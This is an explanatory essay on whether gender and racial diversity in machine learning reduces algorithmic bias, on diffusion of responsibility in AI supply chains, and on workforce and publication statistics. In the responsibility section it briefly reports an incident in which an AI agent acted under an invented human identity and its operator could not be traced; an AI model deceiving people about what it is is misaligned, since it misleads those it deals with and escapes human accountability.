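# Gender and racial diversity in machine learning and the diffusion of responsibility for harm

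## Two claims about why AI systems cause harm

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer finds patterns in many examples instead of following rules written by hand. Employers use such systems to rank job applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, and police forces to match faces. Some of these systems work worse for women than for men, or for Black people than for white people. Two common explanations concern the people and organisations behind the systems. The diversity claim is that the field employs too few women and too few members of some racial groups, and so overlooks harms to them. The responsibility claim is that so many people and organisations contribute to an AI system that each leaves the checking to somebody else, and nobody acts.

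Training data are the examples from which a system learns, such as past job applications with the hiring decisions attached, or photographs with names. Algorithmic bias is systematic error or worse treatment that affects one group more than another, whether or not anyone involved is prejudiced. For example, a speech recogniser is biased if it mishears Scottish callers twice as often as English ones. Team composition is the mix of gender, race and background among the people who build or test a system. An under-represented group is one whose share of the field is well below its share of a stated comparison population, such as the national population. The choice of comparison matters because a group can be under-represented relative to the national population but not relative to this year's computer science graduates.

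### The diversity claim

*Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a review of the literature on gender, race and AI, is one of the fullest statements of the diversity claim. It was published by the AI Now Institute, then at New York University. West and colleagues argued that the shortage of women and Black staff and the bias in AI products, which companies and researchers had treated as separate problems, are "two versions of the same problem" and can only be solved together. A handful of companies and elite university laboratories build nearly all large AI systems, and the people who work there are mostly white, affluent and male. Their workplaces have a record of discrimination, and their assumptions shape what gets built and for whom. The products are then used in hiring, health care, schools and courts, where they repeat existing patterns of discrimination. West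 and colleagues called this a feedback loop, in which the same groups are harmed both as employees and as people on whom the systems are used.

Their leading example is an experimental Amazon tool, reported by Reuters in 2018, that ranked job applicants by comparing them with earlier hires. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" and those of graduates of all-women's colleges. Amazon's own engineers caught the fault and made the tool treat such terms neutrally, but they could not be sure that this had fixed the problem, and the company dropped the tool. The case fits the loop, since Amazon's past hiring shaped a tool that would have influenced whom it hired next. But past hiring affected the tool through the training data, and nothing in the case shows that a more mixed group of engineers would have built a better tool from the same records.

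West and colleagues also doubted that a more diverse staff would by itself solve the deeper problems, and they thought that nobody should build certain systems, such as software that guesses sexual orientation from a face.

A year later, Kuhlman, Jackson and Chunara (2020) made a narrower case to fellow researchers in *No computation without representation*, which was mostly limited to North America. They reviewed the 2019 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found that 44 of 57 experiments on bias dealt with race or gender. The research was therefore mainly about women and racial minorities, few of whom worked in the field.

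Kuhlman and colleagues tied this absence to particular technical faults. Some data sets leave groups out. Others do not record who belongs to which group, so nobody can check for bias. Designers also sometimes pick the wrong target. American hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients who needed extra care, and its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients, so Black patients with a given risk score were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Kuhlman and colleagues suggested that a diverse team might have spotted this before release.

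Their argument also has a formal part. A common test of bias compares how often a system gives the good outcome to two groups:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0)|

Here Ŷ = 1 means the system predicts or grants the good outcome, A is the person's group, and P is probability. If a system recommends treatment to 30% of one group and 20% of the other, the gap is 0.10. A gap of zero counts as fair, but Kuhlman and colleagues argued that it can be misleading. Suppose doctors trust some patients less to use pain medication properly. That distrust affects who gets effective care, but the data do not record it, so the formula cannot account for it. Someone has to know about the distrust and look for it. The researchers expected people from the affected groups, and social scientists who work with them, to be better placed to do this.

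Kuhlman and colleagues did not compare teams, so their remark about the hospital algorithm is a conjecture about what a diverse team could have caught. The claim is still current among software practitioners, and *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) lists "Homogeneous Team Composition" among the warning signs of a biased product. But *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) notes that little empirical work had examined how a team's diversity affects the fairness of what it makes.

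### Four routes from a team to a system

The claim that "diversity reduces bias" can mean several things, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems* (Fazelpour and De-Arteaga, 2021) criticizes many calls for a more diverse workforce for not making clear how diversity would help, which invites gestures that don't change the product. The paper examines each stage of making a system, and its analysis suggests four points at which team composition could matter: choosing the problem, building the system, labelling and testing, and noticing a harm and speaking up about it.

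The choice of problem comes before any code, and the same prediction can serve different ends. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga give the example of predicting who will fail to repay a loan. One institution could use the forecast to offer struggling students early help, while another could use it to shame borrowers in front of their social network. People with different lives may choose different problems or foresee different consequences. To support this route, researchers would have to show that members of different groups pick different topics when free to do so, and that this difference affects the resulting products. Programmers often have no say in the choice of problem. American state governments tend to decide the purpose of a tool that predicts reoffending and then hire an outside firm to develop it, so the mix of people in the government office matters more than the mix at the firm.

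Developers choose a system's data, measure of success and type of model. A developer whose face a camera has failed to detect may think to check for that failure. Experiments can test fairly directly whether developers' backgrounds matter in this way, by giving developers of different backgrounds the same task and comparing the errors of their finished systems across groups. The task has to leave room for judgement, though, because research on work groups in general, which Fazelpour and De-Arteaga review, suggests that diversity helps most with complex and open-ended problems and least where people follow prescribed steps.

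Many systems also learn from raters, people whom companies pay to label data or judge a model's outputs. Other workers do red teaming, deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output. These workers' backgrounds could plausibly matter a good deal. Offensive terms vary widely between Spanish-speaking countries, for example, and a majority may hear nothing wrong in a phrase that the people it targets recognise at once as offensive. For raters' backgrounds to affect a model, raters from different groups would have to label the same items differently, in a consistent direction, and a model that learned from one group's labels would have to behave differently from a model that learned from another's. Disagreement among raters is not enough, since developers often merge several people's labels into one. For background to matter in red teaming, testers from different groups would have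 to find different faults.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga draw on social psychology to explain how relations between colleagues affect whether people speak up. In a group whose members look alike, people assume that the others already know what they know, so they don't share it. They also hold back dissent, and resent it more when it comes from one of their own. In a mixed group, people expect differences, so they share more and examine what they hear more closely. This can happen even when nobody brings special knowledge. However, mixed groups in one set of experiments felt less comfortable and less certain, even though they performed better on objective measures. Reviews that pool many studies have found overall effects of social diversity on performance ranging from positive to slightly negative, with better results where power is more evenly spread and leaders support the newcomers.

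Interviews can show that an employee's warning sometimes changes a product, but it is harder to show that team composition makes this happen more often. Researchers would need records of warnings and their results from teams with different compositions, including teams where nobody gave a warning.

### Biased data as the rival explanation

A sceptic could argue that engineers' gender and race matter little, because if society's records are biased, any competent engineer who trains a system on them will reproduce the bias. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with about 400 engineers that compared the effects of biased data and biased programmers. Biased training data caused most of the bias in the engineers' predictions, and the experimenters found no evidence that women or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They still thought that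 both probably contribute in the world at large.

Fazelpour and De-Arteaga object to drawing wider conclusions from that result. The engineers worked alone, and the experimenters had already fixed the problem, the measure of success and the variables, so the engineers had no colleagues to persuade and no opportunity to question the purpose of the work. The objection seems right. The finding counts against a simple version of the building route but does not test the others.

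Data and people are also hard to separate as causes of harm, because people choose the data. Only 7% of the images in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of face images, show Black people. West and colleagues trace the collection's gaps to its source, news media of the early 2000s, which mostly pictured white men in positions of celebrity and power. The press created the imbalance, but somebody chose to use its images, just as somebody chose cost as the stand-in for medical need. De Souza Santos and colleagues list eight sources of bias in AI systems, and several are decisions a team makes, such as developers' assumptions, incomplete requirements and unrepresentative testing.

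Blaming the data does not rebut the diversity claim if a different team, with the same budget and access, would have chosen other data or tested the data it had. If every available record carries the bias, as Amazon's hiring history did, the team's make-up can affect only whether anyone notices the bias and whether the company goes ahead with the system.

### Three reasons for wanting diversity

People often defend diversity on one ground and attack it on another. The simplest ground is fair access. Jobs in AI bring money and influence, and shutting people out of them is wrong whatever the products are like. West and colleagues thought this reason alone made the matter urgent. The second ground is the hope that diverse teams make better systems, which is the diversity claim itself. The third is legitimacy, the idea that people who must live under a decision should have some part in making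 it. West and colleagues put this as a question: "Who gets to decide?"

Of the arguments for diversity, only the claim that it leads to better systems depends on experiments and records. A company that turned away qualified women would wrong them even if every study found that diversity had no effect on the systems. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against resting the whole case for diversity on performance for a related reason. Doing so treats the absence of marginalised people as normal and expects them to earn their place by showing a benefit.

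The grounds also imply different measures of representation. Assessing fair access means comparing a company's staff with the people who could do the work. Legitimacy may require more than a proportional share. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga argue that when a public body debates a tool that predicts reoffending, justice can require Black, Latinx and Indigenous communities to have a larger presence than their share of the population, because the criminal justice system has harmed them disproportionately. Recruitment by companies would not meet that requirement, because a Black engineer at a software firm has no mandate to represent Black defendants.

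### The responsibility claim

A hypothetical example illustrates the responsibility claim. A supplier sells 200,000 labelled photographs of moles and skin cancers, nearly all on pale skin. A developer trains a model on them and sells it to a chain of clinics as a screening tool. The supplier assumes that the developer will check whether the photographs suit the purpose. The developer assumes that the supplier gathered a balanced set and that the clinics will try the tool on their own patients first. The clinics assume that a medical product on sale must have passed its maker's tests. For two years the tool misses cancers on dark skin. Nobody lied, but nobody combined what the supplier knew about the source of the photographs, what the developer knew about the tool's overall error rate and what the clinics knew about their patients.

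More diverse hiring might have helped here, up to a point. A dark-skinned engineer at the developer could well have asked about dark skin, but she might not have pursued the question if she believed that trials on patients were the clinics' job. Even with a clear duty to test, the developer could still have tested at length and missed the fault if nobody on its staff thought of skin colour.

Researchers call such a series of organisations an AI supply chain. It usually includes a provider, which makes the system available, and a deployer, which uses it on people. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how a provider's update to a model can introduce a new bias into a product that depends on it, without the deployer knowing or being able to reverse the change. The deployer then blames the model, while the provider blames the way the deployer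 built it into the product. Hopkins and colleagues call this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which an injured person may go from one support desk to the next without redress.

The last organisation in an AI supply chain may honestly not know about a system's risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons: suppliers withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons; they may not know that they have created a risk; or the risk arises only when components from different firms interact. How people see their own jobs adds to this. In interviews reported in *Thinking Upstream* (Widder, 2023), developers early in the chain considered their work too general-purpose for ethical scrutiny, while those further along felt unequipped to fix what they had inherited.

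Harm can also arise when nobody has skipped a check. Critch and Russell (2023) list diffusion of responsibility first in *TASRA*, their classification of society-wide risks from AI. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs from many firms interacted and took more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. They also imagine a free prediction tool that employers use to reject applicants who seem likely to be arrested. Some rejected applicants turn to theft, police use the same tool to decide whom to investigate, and the new arrests feed the next round of predictions. A rule that made each firm test its own component would not catch this, because the harm comes from how the components interact.

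The responsibility claim covers two different failures, and evidence of one is not evidence of the other. Before a harm, people may feel less bound to act because others could act too, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Afterwards, it may be hard to find anyone answerable because so many people contributed, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements leave nobody who could answer for the harm at all. In one incident, an AI agent acted under an invented human identity, and nobody could identify its operator. They add that some organisations benefit from such arrangements and keep them in place, in which case better record-keeping alone is unlikely to end them.

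## Counts of women and racial minorities in machine learning

The diversity claim depends on who works in machine learning. Nobody keeps a register of the field, so researchers count people who appear in published papers, online job profiles or degree records. In most of these counts, women make up between a fifth and a third, and their share is smaller at senior levels. There are fewer figures on race, and they are nearly all American and easy to misread.

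### Women among researchers, employees and leaders

Much of the recent data appears in the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of statistics from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. LinkedIn released a study of its members' job histories in August 2026. The main source for universities is the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, in which the Computing Research Association asks North American computing departments about their students and staff.

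| Group | Place and year | Women's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn members with AI jobs or skills | US, 2025 | 34.3% | Stanford HAI |
| New doctorates in AI-software subjects | US, 2024 | 31% | Stanford HAI |
| AI authors and inventors | US, 2025 | 27.7% | Stanford HAI |
| People hired into AI jobs | US, 2025 | 26% | LinkedIn |
| New computer science doctoral students | US and Canada, 2025–26 | 24% | Computing Research Association |
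| New "members of technical staff" | US, 2025 | 18% | LinkedIn |
| Top AI leadership posts at AI companies | 27 countries, 2026 | 13% | LinkedIn |

The data company Zeki identified the authors and inventors from visible AI work, such as research papers, shared data sets and new models. Of the 21 countries in the breakdown, Saudi Arabia had the highest share of women, 32.3%, and Japan the lowest, 17.5%. The Saudi figure covers only about 3,400 people, compared with about 220,000 in the United States. In almost every country, the share of women stayed flat from 2010 to 2025 while the field grew, so women must have made up roughly the same share of newcomers as of people already in the field.

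Zeki's data cannot give a worldwide share of women because they leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country and accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024.

LinkedIn's wider category of "AI talent" includes anyone who holds or has held an AI job or who shows at least two AI engineering skills. A business analyst who took some courses and listed the skills could qualify without having published a paper or shipped a product. The wider definition probably explains much of the difference between 34.3% and 27.7%. The trend is the same in this category. Stanford HAI found that women's share of AI talent had stayed mostly flat since 2016 in the countries it covers.

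Women made up 26% of hires into AI jobs, compared with 50% of hires into all other occupations. Those other occupations include nursing, teaching and shop work, while 91% of AI workers have at least a bachelor's degree, often a technical one. In 2024 women earned 27% of American bachelor's degrees in AI-software subjects, a category in which Stanford HAI includes computer programming and applied mathematics, so they are hardly under-represented among AI hires relative to these graduates. This comparison is rough, because many AI jobs require a higher degree, and women's share was 36% at master's level and 31% among new doctorates.

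Men took 82% of jobs as members of technical staff in 2025, according to Axios' *Women are missing out on the AI jobs boom* (2026). AI laboratories give this title to people who combine research with engineering. The supply of graduates does not explain women's 18% share, which is below their share of AI-software graduates at every level, from two-year degrees to doctorates. The gap probably has little to do with laboratories hiring people who graduated years ago, when fewer women studied the subject, because women's share of AI authors was about the same in 2010 as in 2025.

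Men and women took roughly equal numbers of jobs as data annotators, who label data, but women are scarce among the developers who build the systems. Axios gave a median advertised salary of $51,000 for annotators and $223,000 for members of technical staff.

Women are even scarcer in senior management. They make up 13% of AI leaders in the "C-suite", or top executives, at companies where AI talent is at least a tenth of the workforce. This LinkedIn figure covers 27 countries, although the note on methods gives the number as 24. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade magazine, reported that the analysis covered roughly 15,000 companies and that the equivalent share outside AI was about 19%. Women therefore fall 37 percentage points short of an even split at AI companies and about 31 points short elsewhere, so most of the shortfall is common to business in general.

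### Figures for individual companies

None of these counts gives separate figures for the staff of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, the workforces that matter most to a claim about how powerful systems turn out. Of the 95 notable AI models that the AI Index listed for 2025, industry alone produced 87. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. A count of 220,000 American authors, or of 15,000 companies, could stay the same while the make-up of those few workforces changed completely. The closest figure is the 18% for members of technical staff, but it also covers any start-up that uses the title. The counts also do not separate out people who work on AI safety, so they cannot show whether that much smaller field has a similar make-up.

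Figures for single companies were easier to find in 2019, when West and colleagues published their review. ITPro's *AI Industry "overwhelmingly" white and male* reported their findings that women made up 20% of AI professors, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. They also found that 2.5% of Google's entire workforce, including sales and office staff, was Black.

The series that use one definition throughout, Zeki's from 2010 and LinkedIn's from 2016, show almost no change in the share of women. Google's 10% in 2019 is not comparable with the 18% or 26% of 2025, because the 2019 figures cover everyone in a research group at one company, while the 2025 figures cover a single year's recruits across the country.

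Google, Microsoft and Meta used to publish yearly breakdowns of their staff by gender and race, but Wired reported in late 2025 that all three had stopped, at a time of political pressure on diversity programmes. Outsiders can therefore compare Google's 2.5% with figures for some years after 2019, but not with the present. The old reports covered whole companies or all technical staff and did not single out AI teams, but they were the only regular public figures on race at these companies. LinkedIn's August release breaks AI jobs down by gender and education but not by race.

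### Race and the choice of denominator

Stanford HAI likewise gives no racial breakdown of its authors and inventors. The best evidence on race therefore comes from American universities, and there a single number can mean very different things. In the 2025 Taulbee Survey, departments reported 2,803 new doctoral students in computer science. Of these, 37 were Black US residents. Their share depends on whom one divides by:

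| Compared with | Number of students | Share who are Black US residents |
|---|---|---|
| All new doctoral students | 2,803 | 1.3% |
| Students of known residency and, if resident, known race | 2,450 | 1.5% |
| All US residents | 780 | 4.7% |
| US residents of known race | 652 | 5.7% |

All four percentages are correct. The 652 are the 780 residents minus the 128 whose race the departments did not report. The large drop between the bottom row and the top comes from 1,798 non-resident students, mostly people from abroad on student visas, and another 225 whose residency and race were both missing.

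The right denominator depends on the question. To judge whether Black Americans have a fair chance of entering the field, one can compare their share of students with their share of the US population, which is about 14%. The population figure excludes people who live in other countries, so the student figure should exclude students from abroad. The fair match is therefore 5.7%, which is about 40% of their population share. Using 1.3% instead would make the shortage look about four times worse, because most of the students in that denominator came from other countries. The 1.3% figure is right for estimating what share of a typical doctoral programme grew up Black in America.

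American education statistics record race only for residents, so neither percentage gives the share of all new students who are Black. Students from Lagos or Mexico City are counted as "nonresident", not as Black or Hispanic. Asian residents are 8.2% of new students, but that figure leaves out most Asian students, including everyone who came from China or India on a visa. Non-residents are 64% of new computer science doctoral students, so the racial categories cover only a minority of the intake. In AI-software subjects, Stanford HAI found that non-residents earned 55% of doctorates and 67% of master's degrees in 2024.

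This matters for the diversity claim because that claim depends on what people know. A Black engineer from Atlanta may have met American doctors who distrust some patients with pain medication, while one from Lagos may not have, though both might notice that a camera fails on dark skin. US categories would include the first engineer as Black and leave out the second. If the second became a permanent resident, the categories would put both in the same group.

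The categories fit even worse outside the United States. India has about 50,000 of Zeki's authors and inventors, the second-largest group in the data. Nearly all of them would be "Asian" on an American form, which would not show their caste, religion or language, though an Indian system might treat people unequally on any of these grounds. A global count by race would need categories that mean something in each country, so the results from different countries could not simply be added up.

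The American data also support only part of the common description of the field as white and male. Men are the majority at every level. But white students were 47% of new computer science doctoral students among residents of known race, and Asian students 35%, while non-Hispanic white people make up more than half of the US population. Stanford HAI compared AI-software graduates with all graduates and found that white students were somewhat under-represented at every level except the doctorate. Black, Hispanic and Native American students were under-represented at every level, and Asian students were over-represented. West and colleagues were describing the people who run and staff large companies and elite laboratories, who may well differ from recent students.

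The Taulbee Survey also suggests where the shortage arises. Across all the computing doctoral programs it covers, women were 24% of applicants of known gender, 26% of those accepted and 25% of those who enrolled. Among US residents of known race, Black students were 5.2% of applicants, 6.0% of those accepted and 6.8% of those who enrolled. Neither group's share falls at admission, so most of the gap must already exist when people decide whether to apply. The evidence on race is weaker than it looks, however, because departments did not report the race of 44% of domestic applicants, and one person may apply to several departments.

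The shortage also varies within computing. In schools of information, which study how people and organisations use technology, 14 of the 75 new doctoral students who were residents of known race were Black (19%). Women were 46% of all new doctoral students in these schools. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a company could change the mix of its applicants by recruiting from different departments.

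Trends over time are harder to establish. According to Stanford HAI's earlier figures, 2.4% of new US-resident AI doctorates in 2019 were African American and 3.2% were Hispanic. In 2025, the equivalent shares for computer science as a whole, among residents of known race, were 2.6% (14 people) and 4.8%. The Black share of graduates was less than half the 5.7% share among new students, and there are two likely explanations. Departments may have started admitting more Black students since the 2025 graduates began their studies, in which case the share of graduates should soon rise. Or Black students may leave more often before finishing. Researchers would have to follow the same students from entry to graduation to tell which is right.

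### Guessing gender from names

University departments usually record students' gender, but papers, patents and many job profiles don't, so researchers who want to count the women in those sources usually infer gender from first names. A program looks up each name in a large table, built for instance from birth records, and finds what proportion of people with that name are women. It labels the person a woman if that proportion is above, say, 90%, a man if it is below 10%, and unknown otherwise. Most researchers then drop the unknowns and calculate the share of women from the rest.

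Using a program to infer gender from names works tolerably for names such as Maria or John. It fails for authors who sign with initials and for names whose usual gender varies by country, such as Andrea, which is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany. Chinese names are particularly difficult because the written characters often hint at gender, and spelling the names in Roman letters removes those hints. The method cannot count non-binary people because the program has only two labels.

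Wrong guesses do more than add noise. If the true share of women is s, and the program mislabels a fraction e of women and the same fraction of men, the measured share is

s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

The first term counts the women whom the program labels correctly, and the second counts the men whom it mistakes for women. Suppose women are 20% of a field and the error rate is 10%. Out of every 100 people, the program labels 18 of the 20 women correctly but also labels 8 of the 80 men as women, so the measured share is 26%. If the error rate is the same for both groups, the program mislabels more men than women in a male-dominated field, which makes the field look more balanced than it is. The error rate may also vary between countries. If Zeki relied on names, some of the difference between Japan's 17.5% and Saudi Arabia's 32.3% could come from how accurately a program classifies Japanese and Arabic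 names.

Dropping names whose gender a program can't guess can also bias the count. If the program discards half of the Chinese names and few of the English ones, the final percentage gives too much weight to authors with English names. That percentage will be wrong if the two groups have different shares of women, even when every guess is right.

### Missing answers

Departments' own records also have gaps, and the gaps are growing. The Computing Research Association reported that, among departments that had responded every year since 2020, the number of new doctoral students of unknown gender rose 13% in a year. In the full 2025 survey, departments gave no gender for 331 of the 2,803 new computer science students. The published share of women, 24%, is 593 of the 2,472 students whose gender was known. The share among all new students could be anywhere from 21%, if none of the 331 were women,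 to 33%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is wider than any change over the past decade in the other counts.

Part of the growth in missing gender data probably comes from the rise in international applications. Departments had no gender recorded for 17% of international doctoral applicants, compared with 5% of domestic ones. In departments that reported consistently, international applications rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025. As international applicants become a larger share of the pool, more gender data will be missing even if applicants are as willing to answer as before.

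The number of departments completing the survey also fell, from 179 in 2020 to 141 in 2025. Much of that drop occurred because fewer departments received invitations, since the response rate was 64% in 2020 and 62% in 2025, after a dip to 50% in 2024. But the Computing Research Association warned that larger, more research-intensive departments may respond more consistently, so an apparent trend in the share of women could reflect a change in which departments responded. It now bases most of its trend figures on departments that reported every year, of which there are only 63 for doctoral programmes. This makes the trends more reliable but less informative about the departments that dropped out.

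### Whom the public thinks AI serves

For *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), Harvard's Shorenstein Center, which studies media and politics, surveyed more than 5,000 American adults. Both men and women tended to say that AI development and AI-generated content represent men's needs and perspectives better than women's.

Respondents cannot see inside an AI company, so their answers are poor evidence of how AI systems treat people. Many may have been describing what they read in the news. In a sample of more than 78,000 American news articles about AI, the Shorenstein Center found that headlines named men 14.6 times as often as women, and that articles cited men as experts 4.3 times as often. The second ratio means that women were about 19% of the experts cited. That is below their 27.7% share of American authors and inventors but above their 13% share of top AI leadership posts, so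 whether journalists overlook women depends on which experts they should be calling. The survey answers are more relevant to legitimacy. If both men and women believe that AI is made with men in mind, companies will find it harder to persuade women that women had a fair part in the decisions, however the systems treat them.

The same study gives reason for caution about counts based on self-reports. Women were more likely than men to report that they had never used AI, but desktop browsing records showed no statistically significant difference in whether they had ever used it. Among those who had, men spent 4.6% of their browsing time on AI and women 2.9%. Some of the reported gap may reflect a difference in confidence. *Men Are Shaping the Future of AI* (Yildirim, 2026) reported that when the researchers showed people a list of supposedly influential figures in AI, some of them invented,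 men were more likely to claim that they recognised every name. Men and women answered questions about AI incorrectly at about the same rate, but women more often said that they did not know.

LinkedIn members write their own profiles, so if men are more willing than women to list AI skills they barely have, the broad category of AI talent will include too many men, and women's true share of people with those skills could be higher than 34.3%. Nobody has measured the size of this effect. It would not affect the figures for job titles or degrees, which employers and universities confer.

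## Publication records on who studies what

Papers and patents have named authors and a subject, so researchers can use them to check whether people from different groups choose different problems. Headcounts can't be used for this because they only show who is in the field.

### Who writes about machine learning and society

Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, expected women and Black and Hispanic researchers to be more likely than others to study the social effects of machine learning. They took all 71,605 machine learning papers that were on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, as of September 2020. Authors tag their own papers by subject, and 1,077 of these papers (1.5%) were also tagged "computers and society". Tao and Varshney sorted the 103,094 authors by whether none, some or all of their machine learning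 papers had that tag.

They estimated gender and race from names, using probabilities instead of fixed labels. A name that the software rated 70% likely to be a man's counted as 0.7 of a man and 0.3 of a woman. The averages were:

| Papers on society | Authors | Women | Black | Hispanic | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99,460 | 20.9% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 49.7% | 37.0% |
| Some | 1,730 | 22.3% | 5.5% | 7.3% | 50.4% | 36.7% |
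| All | 1,904 | 27.4% | 7.1% | 9.7% | 56.6% | 26.6% |

The trends for women, Black and Hispanic authors were all statistically significant and in the expected direction. But the racial result is weaker than it looks, because the Asian share falls by ten percentage points, which raises every other group's share, including that of white authors. Among non-Asian authors, the Black share rises only from 9.0% to 9.7% and the Hispanic share from 12.2% to 13.2%. The software was also trained on American census surnames and Florida voter records, and it tends to confuse Hispanic names with those of white southern Europeans.

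The result for women is more robust because it also appears within each racial group. Among authors whose names the software classed as white, women were about 18% of those with no papers on society and 26% of those with only papers on society. Among authors whose names it classed as Hispanic, the figures were 17% and 28%.

Most of the demographic difference between authors who write about society and those who don't comes from people whose only machine learning papers are about society, some of whom may be lawyers or sociologists who work mainly in other fields. Authors who have also published other machine learning papers closely resemble those with none on society. The difference may therefore reflect who enters from other fields as much as what machine learning researchers choose to study.

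Raising women's share to half of all authors would also have a small effect on the field. The averages imply that, among all the authors, roughly 4.2% of women and 3.3% of men had written at least one paper on society. If those rates held, the share of authors who had done so would rise from 3.5% to about 3.8%.

Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, found a wider gap using pronouns from authors' biographies and professional profiles rather than guessing gender from names. Tint searched the main archive of papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for 15 terms and took the 50 top-ranked authors for each. Women were 34% of the authors for "bias", "fairness" and "ethics", and 18% for twelve other topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition. Errors in name-guessing software therefore can't fully explain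 the gender gap. Geography may explain part of it, since 27% of the authors on other topics worked in Asia, compared with 10% of those on fairness.

Two papers with the same topic label can address different questions. *Gender Diversity in AI Research* (2019), by Stathoulopoulos and Mateos-Garcia of the British innovation foundation Nesta, compared the wording of abstracts from a set of 74,407 AI papers. The researchers converted each abstract into numbers, so that abstracts with similar vocabulary ended up close together. Papers with at least one female author generally resembled each other more than they resembled all-male papers. In British papers on society from 2012 and 2015, words such as "fairness", "health" and "gender" were more prominent when at least one co-author was a woman.

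This is suggestive, but the differences were clear only in certain subjects, countries and years. Whether a paper has "at least one woman" among its authors also depends heavily on team size. Women were 13.8% of the authors in this set, so if teams formed at random, 26% of two-author papers and 59% of six-author papers would include a woman. Large and small teams may write about different things whatever their gender mix.

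### Women inventors and women's health

Patents are closer than papers to finished products, and the evidence from them is stronger. Koning, Samila and Ferguson (2021), in *Who do we invent for?*, studied American biomedical patents filed from 1976 to 2010. Koning wrote in The Conversation that they ran the opening text of 441,504 patents through National Library of Medicine software, which classifies medical documents by subject and can identify whether a text concerns women, men or neither in particular.

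Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely than those from all-male teams to focus on women's health, and Koning and colleagues found that the gap persisted across decades and research areas. The 35% is a relative difference, so if 10% of patents from all-male teams had focused on women's health, 13.5% of those from all-female teams would have. For teams made up mostly of women, the increase was 18%, according to *Fewer women receiving biomedical patents means fewer inventions to treat women* (2021), a news report on the research.

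McGill University's *Patently harmful* reports that women inventors were also more likely to check whether an invention affected men and women differently, for instance whether a drug had worse side effects in women. This is much like checking whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes on women's faces.

Koning and colleagues estimated that without the shortage of women inventors, there would have been about 6,500 more inventions for women. The estimate holds only if the women who did not become inventors had the same interests as the few who did. It is also hard to apply to machine learning, because women's health is an established subject that an inventor can choose, while an engineer improving a general-purpose language model has no obvious equivalent. Still, this is the best evidence that who does the work can affect what gets invented.

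### Team gender and citations

Other researchers have asked whether mixed teams do better research, and they usually measure quality by citations, the number of later papers that refer to a work. Zhang, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *Is Higher Team Gender Diversity Correlated with Better Scientific Impact?*, examined 14,004 co-authored papers from the three leading NLP conferences. They measured each team's gender mix as

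B = 1 − (p² + q²)

where p and q are the shares of women and men. B is 0 for a team of one gender and 0.5 for an even split. They then estimated how B related to citations in the two years after publication, allowing for topic, year, the standing of the authors' institutions and some other factors:

ln(citations + 1) = 0.844B − 2.288B² + other terms

Citations rise with a team's gender diversity (B) until B = 0.184, where one gender makes up about 10% of the team, and then fall. Zhang and colleagues put the best range for that share at 5% to 15%.

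Few NLP teams could follow that advice. Most of the papers have two to four authors, and a team needs at least seven people before one person is less than 15% of it. With one woman among four authors, B is 0.375, and the equation predicts about as many citations as for a single-gender team. With one woman and one man, it predicts about 14% fewer. Predicted citations therefore peak among large teams, and the equation accounts for team size only by separating teams of six or more from smaller ones. Some of the apparent benefit of a slight gender mix may come from having many authors. Zhang and colleagues make no causal claim, and they cite a study of 6.6 million medical papers in which evenly balanced teams did best.

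For AI papers on society, Nesta reported a correlation of 0.62 (out of a maximum of 1) between the share of women authors and the number of citations. But the researchers dropped papers with fewer than seven citations and then compared averages, which hides most of the variation between papers. For British papers on optimisation, the correlation was −0.7.

Even a firm link between gender mix and citations would be weak evidence for the diversity claim, because citations show how often other researchers found a paper useful, not how much harm it prevented. A better method for identifying people in crowds could collect thousands of citations, including from people who build surveillance systems, while a report that leads one hospital to stop using a biased algorithm might collect three. If a team spots and fixes a fault early, there may be no paper to cite.

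### What the most cited papers discuss

The most cited papers in machine learning contain almost no discussion of harm. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) analysed 100 highly cited papers from the 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences.

Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of these papers, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and noted any quality that a sentence presented as desirable, such as speed or novelty. They began with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, worked through ten papers together until they agreed, and added other qualities as they found them. They also graded each paper on two four-step scales, one for how well it tied the work to a social need and one for how fully it discussed possible harm. Two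 people separately coded 40% of the papers. Their agreement was 0.60 and 0.79 on the two grades and 0.45 on the qualities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so the grades are more dependable than the qualities.

Of the 100 papers, 98 did not mention any possible harm, one mentioned it in passing, and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on face-swapping and on identifying people in images. Sixty-eight papers mentioned no social need, and only 15 made any real attempt to explain how the work would meet one. None mentioned justice, while 96 promoted their performance and 77 their novelty.

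Birhane and colleagues argue that even performance is not a neutral measure, because the papers they studied nearly always averaged accuracy over all cases. Suppose a system is right 97% of the time for a group that makes up 90% of the data and 77% of the time for everyone else. Its average accuracy is 95%, which looks excellent.

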